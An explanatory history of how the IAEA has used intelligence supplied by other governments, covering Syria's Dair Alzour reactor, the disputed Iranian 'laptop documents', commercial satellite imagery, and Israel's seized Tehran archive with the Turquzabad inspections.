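Syria said the uranium had come from Israel's missiles. Weapons that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA thought the missiles were an unlikely source because of the particles' shape and their distribution across the site. Israel knew what its missiles contained but gave the IAEA no additional information. The uranium was also slightly hard to reconcile with the American account that nobody had put nuclear material in the reactor. Workers might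 have carried particles in from a fuel plant, but inspectors had no way to check this.

That November, the IAEA found that the site resembled a reactor site but still did not rule out a non-nuclear use, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*. Syria then refused to let inspectors return to Dair Alzour or see the three other places.

### How the IAEA reached its 2011 judgement

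The IAEA spent the next three years working out what the destroyed building had been. Its report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), distinguishes between images supplied by governments and those the agency obtained commercially.

Analysts measured the building in commercial images from 2001 to 2007 and found it similar in size to the Yongbyon reactor. They needed governments' help to see inside. Two member states supplied images taken shortly after the bombing, which showed a central hall, a round radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The IAEA bought a radar image from the same period and found that it agreed with the governments' images, as far as its lower resolution allowed. This comparison gave the agency some protection against a doctored image.

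Syria's account of the water supply was easier to test. Syria said the pumps on the river served a water treatment plant about 5 kilometres away, but before the bombing they were not connected to it. Pipes carried river water to the building that was later destroyed and back, and the pumps could have cooled a reactor with a heat output of 25 megawatts. After the bombing, Syria removed part of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. Inspectors had seen the pumps themselves, so this finding depended less on what other governments chose to show them.

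Another clue came from purchase records, which showed that Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. The Syrian agency stopped further deliveries after the bombing.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It acknowledged that it could not prove this absolutely and had to draw reasonable inferences. It made no judgement about the three other places because it had too little information.

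On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The finding was probably easier to oppose because the building no longer stood, but both countries also had political reasons to protect Syria. The Security Council imposed no penalty.

### Findings since the change of government

In 2024, President Bashar al-Assad's government allowed the IAEA to take samples at the three places linked to Dair Alzour. Samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new government promised inspectors unrestricted access.

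On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared, and inspectors visited it in August. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the inspectors also saw large stocks of graphite at another location.

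Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment that matched a reactor's, and the IAEA then confirmed that Syria had been building one. It also confirmed that the three other sites were linked to Dair Alzour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). One was for processing uranium or making fuel. The other two had held construction materials, and Syria had planned to use one of them for reprocessing. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two further locations.

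Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said on 7 September that the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Two days later the Board unanimously ended the case against Syria and asked Grossi to keep it informed about continuing work. Four Arab governments had proposed the resolution (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*, 2026).

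The American allegations from 2008 were therefore right about the reactor and related sites. But inspectors could confirm them only after Syria's government changed, and the confirmation came nearly 19 years after the bombing.

| | North Korea | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence of a breach | The IAEA's own samples | Another government's allegation |
| Site when the IAEA received the pictures | Standing, but partly hidden | Bombed, cleared and built over |
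| Samples from the disputed site | None | Uranium, graphite and steel |
| Pictures of the site | Supplied by a government | Supplied by governments and bought commercially |
| Report to the Security Council | 51 days after the formal demand | Three years after the first visit |
| Later confirmation on site | None | Excavated equipment and a store of fuel |

In North Korea, the IAEA had strong evidence that the declaration was false but could not inspect the sites that might explain why. In Syria, it gained access to the disputed site only after the main evidence was gone.

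### Why governments wait

Israel showed the United States photographs from inside the Syrian building in the spring of 2007. Both governments could have told the IAEA about it months before it was bombed.

States that withhold such evidence often say they are protecting their sources. A photograph from inside a secret building reveals that someone had access to the building, or to the files of someone who did, and the government that owns it will look for that person. A satellite picture is less likely to expose a human source, but it can still show a rival how sharp the camera is.

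Military planners also want surprise. If the IAEA had asked to visit Dair Alzour, Syria would have known that the reactor had been discovered and could have moved air defences or civilians to the site. Israel also had reason to act before the reactor started, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. In April 2008 President George W. Bush gave another reason for the delay, saying that earlier disclosure would have increased the risk of a wider confrontation or Syrian retaliation.

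The need for surprise can explain only why Israel and the United States were silent before the bombing. Fear of retaliation could explain some of their silence afterwards, since Assad was under less pressure to respond while they said little. Protecting sources is a less convincing reason for waiting until April 2008, because the United States then published photographs of the reactor vessel. Syria had meanwhile cleared the site in about seven weeks.

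Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, complained in November 2008 that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" his investigation. He also found it "baffling" that satellite pictures he needed were not available, according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate* (2008). In 2011 the IAEA again regretted that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

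An earlier tip might not have led to an inspection, because Syria might have refused one, as North Korea did. But if the case had moved as fast as North Korea's, the Board could have reported a refusal to the Security Council before September 2007. Other governments would then have known about a standing building that Syria would not let anyone enter. Syria could also have used those months to fuel the reactor or move its equipment elsewhere.

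Inspectors can go first only if the government with the evidence accepts that risk. It is more likely to do so if it expects the IAEA to act quickly and the Security Council to support the agency. Clawson and Schenker warned in 2008 that the IAEA's handling of Syria could determine whether governments brought it urgent cases in future or used force. The Board took until 2011 to find a breach and the Security Council then did nothing, which gave governments little encouragement to bring such cases to the IAEA.

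### What commercial satellites can and cannot show

Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across, went into orbit in 1999, six years after the dispute over Yongbyon. The IAEA reports that analysts in Vienna now use online streaming of satellite images, satellites that return to the same place frequently, and radar, which works at night and through cloud.

With commercial satellite images, inspectors can do much of what American analysts did for them in 1992. They can follow a building's construction, notice a lower storey before soil covers it, and work out when someone hid a waste site. They can also compare a government's image with one they have bought, as they did in the Syrian case.

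Analysts still need to know where to look. Commercial satellite images of Dair Alzour went back to 2001, yet there is no sign that the IAEA suspected the building before Israel bombed it. If each of the roughly 2,800 commercial images from 2025 covered 100 square kilometres, which is an assumption, together they would cover only about one and a half times the area of Syria. Analysts can narrow the search with trade records and published research, but a government with an informer may be able to tell them the exact location.

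Satellite images also show mainly roofs, roads and disturbed ground. Syria built much of the reactor below ground level and hid its shape with extra walls and roofing. The river pumps were visible, but many ordinary buildings use water too. An image of a storage building cannot show whether the metal rods inside are uranium, so inspectors had to go to the undeclared Syrian site to verify the 73 tonnes.

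No one can photograph a site as it looked last month. If no satellite took a suitable picture in the few weeks between the bombing and the clearing, or if the owner of such a picture will not release it, the IAEA cannot replace the missing image by using better cameras later.

Commercial satellite companies are also subject to government control. The United States can restrict what American companies photograph or sell when it sees a threat to national security. The IAEA can reduce the risk of losing access to images by buying from companies in several countries, provided they have photographed the same place at the right time.

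## The Iran laptop documents, 2004–2015

In 2005, the United States showed the IAEA a file of secret Iranian papers that seemed to record studies for a nuclear warhead. The IAEA could not buy anything comparable to check them against, whereas in Syria it could compare a government's photograph of the destroyed reactor with a radar image it had bought. Iran called the papers forgeries, and the IAEA took ten years to reach a final view of what Iran had done.

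Journalists called the file "the laptop documents", after the computer on which someone had supposedly carried it out of Iran. The IAEA called it the "alleged studies" documentation.

### What the file contained

The file came to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran whose annex gives the agency's fullest account of its evidence. Most of the papers dealt with work on uranium, explosives and a missile in 2002 and 2003.

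The uranium papers concerned a "green salt project". Green salt is uranium tetrafluoride, which can be turned into either uranium metal or the gas that centrifuges enrich. Two one-page diagrams showed a laboratory process producing one ton a year and a pilot plant producing 50 tons, according to Gareth Porter, an American journalist who argues that the whole file is a forgery.

An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium evenly from all sides, so its detonators must fire at almost the same moment. The explosives papers described exploding bridgewire detonators, which can do this. They also covered tests of whether the firing equipment would work over a long distance, with the device at the bottom of a deep shaft.

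The missile papers described Project 111, a study of how to fit a round payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile. Six engineering groups had supposedly used computer models to test at least 14 versions of the payload chamber against the stresses of launch and flight.

### Competing accounts of its origin

The United States obtained the file in 2004. In July 2005 Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, presented it to IAEA leaders in Vienna.

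Some people at the IAEA doubted the documents from the start. *Is the Laptop of Death Bogus?* (Lewis 2007) quoted a Guardian report in which an unnamed official found it suspicious that all the data were in English. But the file cannot have been entirely in English, because both Porter and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA describe Persian text in it.

Reporters first heard that someone had stolen a laptop from an Iranian whom German intelligence was trying to recruit. A senior IAEA official later told Porter that this version had been "walked back". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) gives a different account. Intelligence officials had told the institute that the Germans did recruit an Iranian, who passed the records to his wife shortly before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and gave them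 to the Americans. In this version, "laptop" may refer only to how the United States shares sensitive data.

In 2004 Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, said that the material came from an Iranian dissident group. Porter believes that this group was the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed exile movement, and that Israel forged the papers and used the group to deliver them. He points out that Israel wanted to persuade other governments that Iran was building a bomb, and that in 2003 it set up an intelligence unit to brief reporters on the subject. This shows a motive and perhaps a means of delivery, but it does not connect Israel to any of the documents.

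Porter also notes that in Der Spiegel's account, Iran caught the German agent in 2003, but four of the papers concern work finished in early 2004. Either the magazine had the wrong year, some of the papers came from somebody else, or the story is false. No government has published a record of who held the file after it left Iran and before it reached Washington.

### Slides instead of copies

The IAEA asked Iran to respond to the documents. However, ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, told the Board that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. He said that releasing the documents that would not help anyone make a weapon would clearly help his investigation.

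In a speech to the IAEA Board, reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008), Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that Iranian experts had seen only 86 pages, as slides, and had gone through them in three days. If his count is right, Iran saw less than a tenth of the file. He also said that the United States had supplied every document but one, and asked whether a member state could dictate how the Secretariat used the material that state supplied. The IAEA Statute bars staff from taking outside instructions, but a supplier can answer that it is only setting conditions and that the agency is free to refuse the documents.

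Iran could only describe faults it had noticed on a screen. If it had received copies, it could have compared reference numbers, letterheads and signatures with its own archives, and perhaps shown that a number belonged to a different letter. The IAEA had used such comparisons to expose the Niger forgeries. Access to the electronic files would also have let Iran look for signs of when and on what machine they were created.

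The United States had reasons for refusing to release copies. A copy might have led Iran to the person who took the documents, and some pages could have taught other countries about warheads. A guilty government could also use copies to work out exactly what the IAEA knew and admit only that. These reasons are weaker for routine letters, which ElBaradei particularly wanted released because some of them seemed to connect the uranium, explosives and missile work.

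Some of the limits also applied to the IAEA. Its staff met the supplying state several times to ask about its sources and the forensic tests the state had run. The IAEA therefore relied on the supplier for part of the evidence that the documents were genuine.

Iran also withheld information, telling the IAEA that answering some questions would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles. ElBaradei offered ways to protect those secrets, but Iran still did not provide what he had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The argument over copies was still going on in 2012, when Soltanieh claimed that IAEA officials had agreed to hand over documents and then withdrawn the offer, Common Dreams (2012) reported.

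### From the work plan to the May 2008 report

In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan to settle open questions about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA was to give Iran access to the alleged studies papers, and Iran was to assess them once it had received them. This wording left room for a dispute over whether slides were enough.

By February 2008 the IAEA considered six other issues settled, and the alleged studies were the main one left. According to DefenceTalk, the IAEA said the supplying governments had let it show Iran further material only on 15 February. The IAEA's next report was due a week later, and the Security Council was about to vote on more sanctions. Soltanieh asked why Iran had not seen the material two or three years earlier. The suppliers may have been slow to clear it, but the delay left Iran little time to reply before the vote.

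On 25 February Olli Heinonen, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, briefed diplomats from member states, including Iran. The public record of the meeting is one diplomat's notes, which the IAEA never reviewed. Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008) reproduces a summary of them. Heinonen described instructions for staff to use only first names, and a missile flight sequence that ended with an explosion about 600 metres above the ground. In the IAEA's view, that height ruled out conventional, chemical and biological warheads.

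Experts from countries that had not supplied the information helped the IAEA reach this view. Iranian officials accepted part of it in May 2008, agreeing that the papers, if true, would show a nuclear weapons programme. From then on, the main dispute over the missile papers was whether they were genuine.

Heinonen also told the diplomats that several countries' intelligence agencies had provided corroborating evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, wrote "echo chamber warning" beside this claim on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2008). He also noticed that a supposedly new detail, the height of the explosion, had been in the press since March 2005.

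The IAEA's May 2008 report listed 18 documents that the agency had presented to Iran, according to the New York Times' *Nuclear Agency Accuses Iran of Willful Lack of Cooperation* (2008). The report described the information as detailed, generally consistent and apparently drawn from several sources over different periods, but the IAEA did not claim to have authenticated it.

In a 117-page response, Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the papers as forged, concentrating on faults in their form and format. ElBaradei told the Board in June that the allegations were a serious concern and that his staff were still trying to establish whether the papers were authentic. He added that the IAEA had seen no sign that the alleged studies had used nuclear material. Apart from one document about shaping uranium metal, it also had no information that Iran had designed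 or made the nuclear parts of a weapon.

### The 2009 dispute inside the IAEA

IAEA staff disagreed over how much of this evidence to publish. Some had written a 67-page internal paper on the possible military side of Iran's programme, and the paper leaked to the Associated Press in September 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security published further extracts in October and warned that they came from a working document that might change.

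The leaked paper went well beyond ElBaradei's public reports. It assessed that Iran had enough information to design and produce a workable implosion bomb, but judged that Iran could not yet fit one to a Shahab 3 missile with any confidence that it would work.

The paper also claimed that Iran "may still be conducting" a warhead programme. Porter objected in Common Dreams (2009) that documents about 2002 and 2003 could not show what Iran was doing in 2009. He was right about those documents, but the writers also had information from other governments. The extracts do not show which of it, if any, supported the word "still".

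The staff who distrusted the file were mostly outside the safeguards department. David Albright, who ran the institute and knew Heinonen well, told Porter in 2008 that ElBaradei's office considered the papers forgeries. The journalist Mark Hibbs also reported scepticism in the external relations department. Heinonen thought the information was serious enough that Iran had to explain it, but he told Porter in 2010 that he had never claimed the papers were genuine.

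ElBaradei left in November 2009 and Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded him as Director General. In February 2010 the IAEA described the information as "broadly consistent and credible". It had received more evidence since May 2008, including papers that connected the uranium work with the missile work, and this at least partly explains the stronger language. Amano may also have read the evidence differently from ElBaradei, and outsiders could not tell how much each factor contributed.

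### The 2011 annex

In November 2011 Amano published the evidence in the annex to his report on Iran, GOV/2011/65. One state had supplied the laptop file, and more than ten had supplied other information, including procurement and financial records, details of foreign travel, and papers on health and safety and on making explosive parts. The IAEA had added interviews, satellite images, published research and its own inspection findings.

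The IAEA used this information to put together an account of the AMAD Plan, a programme that the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh had supposedly run for Iran's defence ministry. Senior officials ordered a halt in late 2003, after which staff recorded their results and cleaned or disposed of their equipment. Member states said that some of the work later resumed under other organisations, and the IAEA thought some of it might still be going on.

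The IAEA judged the information "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources and was consistent in its technical content, its dates and the people and organisations it named. It also considered the missile papers unlikely to be forged because they were so numerous and complex.

On 18 November the Board passed a resolution of concern by 32 votes to 2, with one abstention. Russia and China voted for it, even though the Russian foreign ministry had said the report contained nothing fundamentally new.

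Robert Kelley, who had helped to disprove the American claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes, was among the annex's best-qualified critics. He had worked both on nuclear weapons in the United States and for the IAEA. In early 2012 he complained that almost everything in the annex was undated or older than 2004, and that the evidence of more recent work was thin. The IAEA had conceded part of this in the annex, saying that it had less information about the years after 2003 and understood them less well. Heinonen, who had left the agency by then, defended the report in an analysis for the Washington Institute but wrote that gaps remained in the IAEA's knowledge.

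### Did many states mean many sources?

The number of supplying states made the case look more broadly sourced than it was. According to the annex, most of the detail about the AMAD Plan came from the laptop file, which one state had supplied. Several other allegations depended on one or two governments. For example, a single state gave inspectors both the design for setting off a hemisphere of explosive at many points and the report that Iran had tested it in 2003.

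Allied intelligence agencies also exchange reports. If a German informer's account reached the United States, Britain and Israel, and all three passed it to the IAEA, their reports would agree even if the informer was lying. The IAEA could rule out a shared source only if each government told it where the information had come from, which is what governments are most reluctant to disclose.

In his memoir, *The Age of Deception* (2011), ElBaradei names Israel as one of the suppliers. He writes that in 2009 Israel gave the IAEA papers about work up to at least 2007, and that agency experts questioned their authenticity. If Porter is right that Israel produced both these papers and the laptop file, the papers could not count as independent support for the file.

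Purchasing records are easier to treat as independent evidence. A government that reports an Iranian enquiry about a high-speed camera may have learned of the enquiry directly from one of its own companies. But such a record shows only that someone wanted the camera, which also has uses outside weapons work.

The IAEA's best-corroborated finding concerned a foreign explosives expert. It learned in three separate ways, including a meeting with him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He was officially there to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. A member state said that he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. His published work also helped the IAEA confirm the size of an explosives chamber that Iran had allegedly installed at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. The IAEA could be confident that an expert with relevant skills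 had worked in Iran, but not that he had worked on a bomb.

### The arguments for forgery

Soltanieh noticed that the papers had no security classification, official stamps or seals. An IAEA official told Porter that this was no "killer argument", because a supplier might have removed the markings. Governments sometimes make small changes to each copy of a secret document to trace leaks, and an intelligence agency that shows a document to outsiders will want to remove such clues. Heinonen's explanation was that a document taken straight from the computer on which someone typed it might not have any markings yet.

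Missing markings are weak evidence of forgery, since genuine papers could have lost them too, but their absence left the IAEA with less to check. The agency could have asked to see unaltered originals. When Porter asked Heinonen whether it had, Heinonen declined to answer, and Porter concludes that nobody asked. The evidence does not establish this, although the IAEA has never said publicly that its staff saw originals.

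In May 2003, an engineering company wrote to Kimia Maadan, an Iranian firm, about delivering an industrial control system. The IAEA's copy of the letter had handwritten notes that mentioned the leaders of the missile project. Iran presented the original, which had no notes, and Soltanieh said IAEA officials accepted it as authentic, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009).

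Porter argues that a forger could have obtained a harmless letter and added the notes to connect Kimia Maadan with the warhead. But an official could also have written on a photocopy, leaving the original unmarked. The letter shows that the file contained at least one genuine Iranian document, but not who wrote the notes. A handwriting expert might have learned more by comparing the notes with writing by the people named in the file.

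The missile drawings are harder to explain. They showed the Shahab 3 with its old cone-shaped nose, but in August 2004 Iran tested a longer-range missile with a nose shaped like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, thought Iran had introduced the changes over the two to five years before that test. Porter asks why engineers would design a nuclear warhead for a missile that Iran was replacing. He adds that a foreign forger could not have known about the new nose until Iran flew it.

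Heinonen replied that Fakhrizadeh's group was separate from the missile programme. He also suggested that the group might have received its orders before Iran chose the new design and then been unable to change its plan, according to Global Issues' *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010). Porter counters that work on the new missile had begun by 2000 and that the file includes a letter from Fakhrizadeh asking a missile manufacturer for data.

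Neither side can settle this without knowing what the manufacturer sent him. Secret programmes often keep their teams apart, and a feasibility study could have used the missile Iran already had. But Heinonen was suggesting what might have happened, without evidence that it did. Of the three main signs of forgery, the old nose cone is the one a genuine file would be least likely to contain.

Porter finds further faults in the green salt papers. Iran's civilian nuclear agency had begun building a conversion plant in 1999, so its defence ministry had little need for a different process. The code number of a related ore project, 5/15, also dated from 1999, before the alleged weapons programme existed. Even Albright wondered why the file covered only these few subjects. Iranian officials spotted technical errors in the diagrams, and Heinonen admitted "technical inconsistencies".

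A poor diagram could come from a careless forger or from engineers with little experience of uranium chemistry. An American analyst suggested that the project was a fallback in case someone bombed the civilian plant. Porter mistakenly describes green salt as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, but this error does not answer his question about why the ministry wanted the project.

### The arguments for authenticity

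Albright reported that nuclear experts who had examined the papers consistently told his institute that they looked authentic. An intelligence official told the institute that so much experimental data would be extremely difficult to fake. The IAEA found that the missile reports agreed with one another, and that the payload matched the dimensions of the explosive system described elsewhere in its evidence.

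The file's consistency is some evidence that it is authentic, because a forger who invents a thousand pages has many chances to make a mistake. It is weaker evidence if the forger had a team of weapons engineers, as a state intelligence agency might. Consistency also does not rule out the possibility that someone added a few false pages to a large number of real ones. The IAEA therefore needed to judge each document separately, although both sides tended to argue about the file as a whole.

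Iran's own statements provided better support for some of the allegations. In 2008 Iran told the IAEA that it had developed exploding bridgewire detonators and fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of one another. It disputed their alleged purpose, saying they were for civil and conventional military use. Two Iranian researchers had described such work at a conference in 2005.

Iran's admissions about names and offices are less useful, because an intelligence agency preparing a forgery would have used real ones. The explosives expert and the purchasing records are stronger evidence because they did not come from the file. They make it more likely that Iran did research relevant to a weapon, but they do little to show whether the green salt diagrams or the drawings of the missile's nose are genuine.

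The IAEA also interviewed a leading member of the black-market network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. He said the network had given Iran design information for a nuclear explosive. His testimony was independent of the laptop file, but it concerned a different transaction. By 2015 the IAEA had found no sign of work in Iran that it could trace to such a design.

### Intelligence in state evaluations, 2012–2014

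The argument over Iran became part of a wider dispute about how the IAEA evaluates every country. The safeguards department was moving towards what it called the state-level concept, which meant planning its work around everything it knew about a state, including information from third parties, instead of applying the same checks to every plant of the same type.

Russian diplomats objected from 2012 onward because they feared that a few governments with large intelligence services could direct suspicion at their rivals, and that the Secretariat would base its conclusions on claims the accused state could not examine. They wanted safeguards to depend on what inspectors could verify. Iran had an obvious interest in this argument, but so did countries with no comparable dispute, such as Brazil and Argentina.

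Supporters of the concept could point to Iraq, where checking only declared plants had failed.

In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Secretariat to explain the state-level concept. The Secretariat's first paper, in August 2013, left many members dissatisfied. After a series of consultations it produced a longer one, GOV/2014/41, in August 2014. There it assured states that the concept created no new rights or duties for them or the IAEA, that the agency would apply it only within each state's safeguards agreement, and that the agency would use the information it collected only for safeguards. The Board took note of the paper that September, and the General Conference welcomed the assurances.

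GOV/2014/41 confirmed that the IAEA could keep using third-party information, which Article VIII of its Statute already allowed. Russia gained a clearer written account of the process and its legal limits, but no ban on using intelligence. The paper also gave an accused state no right to copies of the evidence against it, so the supplier of another file like the Iranian one in 2015 could still have insisted on showing it as slides instead of handing over copies.

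### The December 2015 assessment

In July 2015, on the day Iran and six world powers concluded the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road map to resolve the remaining questions by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August. IAEA staff replied with questions, met Iranian experts and visited several sites. Amano published the results in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68, 2015).

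IAEA visits to Iranian workshops confirmed a few details in the laptop file. The file's missile papers had named three workshops as makers of prototype parts. Iran showed videos of all three, and IAEA staff visited the two still in business. Both matched the file's descriptions, including their capabilities. This did not prove that they had made warhead parts, because a forger who knew Iranian industry well could have chosen real workshops.

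The IAEA had long been looking for the explosives chamber at Parchin. Kelley doubted that Iran would have used such a chamber for the experiments that the 2011 annex described. Iran had let inspectors visit the site twice in 2005, but they did not know which building mattered and chose the wrong areas. After the IAEA asked in February 2012 to see the right building, satellite images showed workers altering it, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground.

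Amano finally entered the building on 20 September 2015 and found no chamber. Iranian staff took the environmental samples under an arrangement that the IAEA said allowed it to authenticate them. Iran claimed that the building had always been used to store chemicals for explosives, but the samples contained no trace of those chemicals. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran also challenged the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph of its own. The IAEA then obtained new images from several sources, one of them commercial, and these images supported earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in 2000.

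The IAEA later corrected or weakened some of its claims. In 2011 it had placed a large explosives test "in the region of Marivan", but it later thought the test was at a location called "Marivan". Anyone searching the region would have been looking in the wrong place. The IAEA also downgraded one piece of its evidence that Iran had worked on a neutron source for starting a nuclear explosion.

| Allegation | Main basis in 2011 | IAEA's position in December 2015 |
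|---|---|---|
| Green salt project | Laptop file | Flawed design, worse than Iran's declared process |
| Fast detonators | Laptop file and Iran's statements | Developed by Iran; relevant to a bomb but also to other uses |
| Explosives chamber at Parchin | Member states, satellite images and published research | Evidence of a cylinder in 2000, but none in the building in 2015 |
| Computer models of a bomb | Member states | Carried out before 2004 and in 2005–2009, but incomplete |
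| Warhead for the Shahab 3 | Laptop file | Two workshops confirmed; no other new information |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | Laptop file and other information from member states | No new information |

The IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. It had no credible sign of such work after 2009, though in 2011 it had warned that some activities might still be under way. It also had no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work.

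This was less than the leaked 2009 paper had suggested and more than Iran admitted. Iran confirmed much of what the IAEA had learned about the organisations involved but still denied that the AMAD Plan had existed.

On 15 December 2015 the Board closed its consideration of the item in a resolution adopted by consensus. Iran had completed the road map's steps on time, although it had not answered every question convincingly, and the six powers wanted to put the nuclear deal into effect. Neither the Board nor the IAEA in its assessment ruled on whether the laptop file was genuine. An archive that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 provided further evidence on the file's authenticity.

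## Israel's seized archive and the Iran inspections, 2018–2026

At the end of January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took away part of Iran's records of its past nuclear weapons work. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the seizure on 30 April and said it comprised about 55,000 pages and about 55,000 computer files. The IAEA's Board had closed the case on Iran's past weapons work a little over two years earlier.

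### What the IAEA received

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the IAEA has the whole archive, which is far larger than the laptop file. With that many papers, the agency's analysts could choose their own leads and compare documents without waiting for a supplier to release a few more pages.

Israel still influenced what the IAEA saw. By Israeli accounts, the agents had only a few hours in the warehouse, took the binders they thought most valuable first and left many safes unopened. "The whole archive" therefore means only what they carried out, and outsiders cannot check whether Israel passed on all of it.

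Iran called the papers fabrications, but most outside experts who saw some of them did not. Scholars from Harvard University's Belfer Center examined samples in Israel in January 2019. They concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons, and that the work had got further than outsiders had realised. Robert Kelley's opinion carries more weight than most because he was a critic of the IAEA's 2011 annex and had been hard to convince before. He told the New York Times that the documents he had seen showed people working on nuclear bombs.

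Albright and colleagues go further, treating the archive as a reliable guide to about 15 major sites besides the four the IAEA was investigating. They fault the agency for using too little of it, and they wanted the Board to refer Iran's case to the Security Council. None of these experts could independently establish where the papers had been before Israel seized them.

### Does the archive support the laptop documents?

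The laptop file and the archive agree on important points. Both concern the AMAD Plan, and Netanyahu showed a design from the archive for a nuclear payload on the Shahab 3, the missile in the laptop drawings. This agreement makes it more likely that the laptop file came from a real programme. It doesn't settle disputes over individual papers, such as who wrote the notes on the letter to Kimia Maadan. The IAEA has published no page-by-page comparison of the two collections.

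The archive is weaker support for the laptop file if Israel was the source of both, as it would be if Porter is right that Israel forged the file. Suppose the archive would match the file 90% of the time if the file were genuine, and 10% of the time if it were forged by someone who had no part in producing the archive. A match would then favour authenticity by 9 to 1. But a forger who produced both would make them match too, say 90% of the time. If there is an even chance that any forger of the file also produced the archive, a forged file would have a matching archive half the time, and a match would favour authenticity by only 1.8 to 1.

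These numbers are invented, and forging tens of thousands of pages would be a huge task. Still, an inspectorate that suspects its evidence comes from a common source needs evidence that the supplier could not have fabricated. The IAEA looked for it at the sites Israel had identified.

### Turquzabad

On 27 September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. He said Iran had already removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material, and he urged Amano, then head of the IAEA, to inspect the warehouse before Iran finished emptying it.

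A public tip also warns the state that has something to hide. Iran had probably been on its guard since the January raid, from which it learned what Israel knew.

Amano replied on 2 October that the IAEA did not take any information at face value and sent inspectors to a site only when needed. If they had gone to Turquzabad immediately, any government could have directed inspections by making a speech. Checking first took time, and inspectors did not enter the site until 2019. Albright and colleagues report that Iran cleared it in 2018 and 2019.

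Even so, the IAEA (2025) reported that the inspectors' environmental samples contained uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people had processed the uranium. The agency told Iran that its explanation was "not technically credible", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran response over undeclared site ‘not credible,’ UN nuclear agency says*.

Iran set out its case most fully in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, cloth, tyres and scrap. It said a tenant had altered the ground slightly at the landlord's request before handing the property back. Iran also said workers had cut up the containers on the spot, whereas the IAEA believed they had been taken away intact. Iran said its investigators could find no explanation for the uranium except sabotage.

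Sabotage is a serious possibility. Israeli agents had already burgled one warehouse in Tehran, and Iran says there were no cameras at Turquzabad until after the media had mentioned it. A few specks of uranium are also easy to carry. But Iran blames sabotage for the uranium at a second site, Varamin, too, so saboteurs would have had to reach both. The IAEA said that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as some from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, an Iranian research centre. To fake that, saboteurs would have needed uranium from the laboratory or a very close match.

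Iran objects that it has never received the data behind this comparison. In May 2025, six years after the sampling, it showed Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards, what it called traces of sabotage and offered more documents later, Iran International reported. In its reply, Iran also mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18%, which it says neither side can explain.

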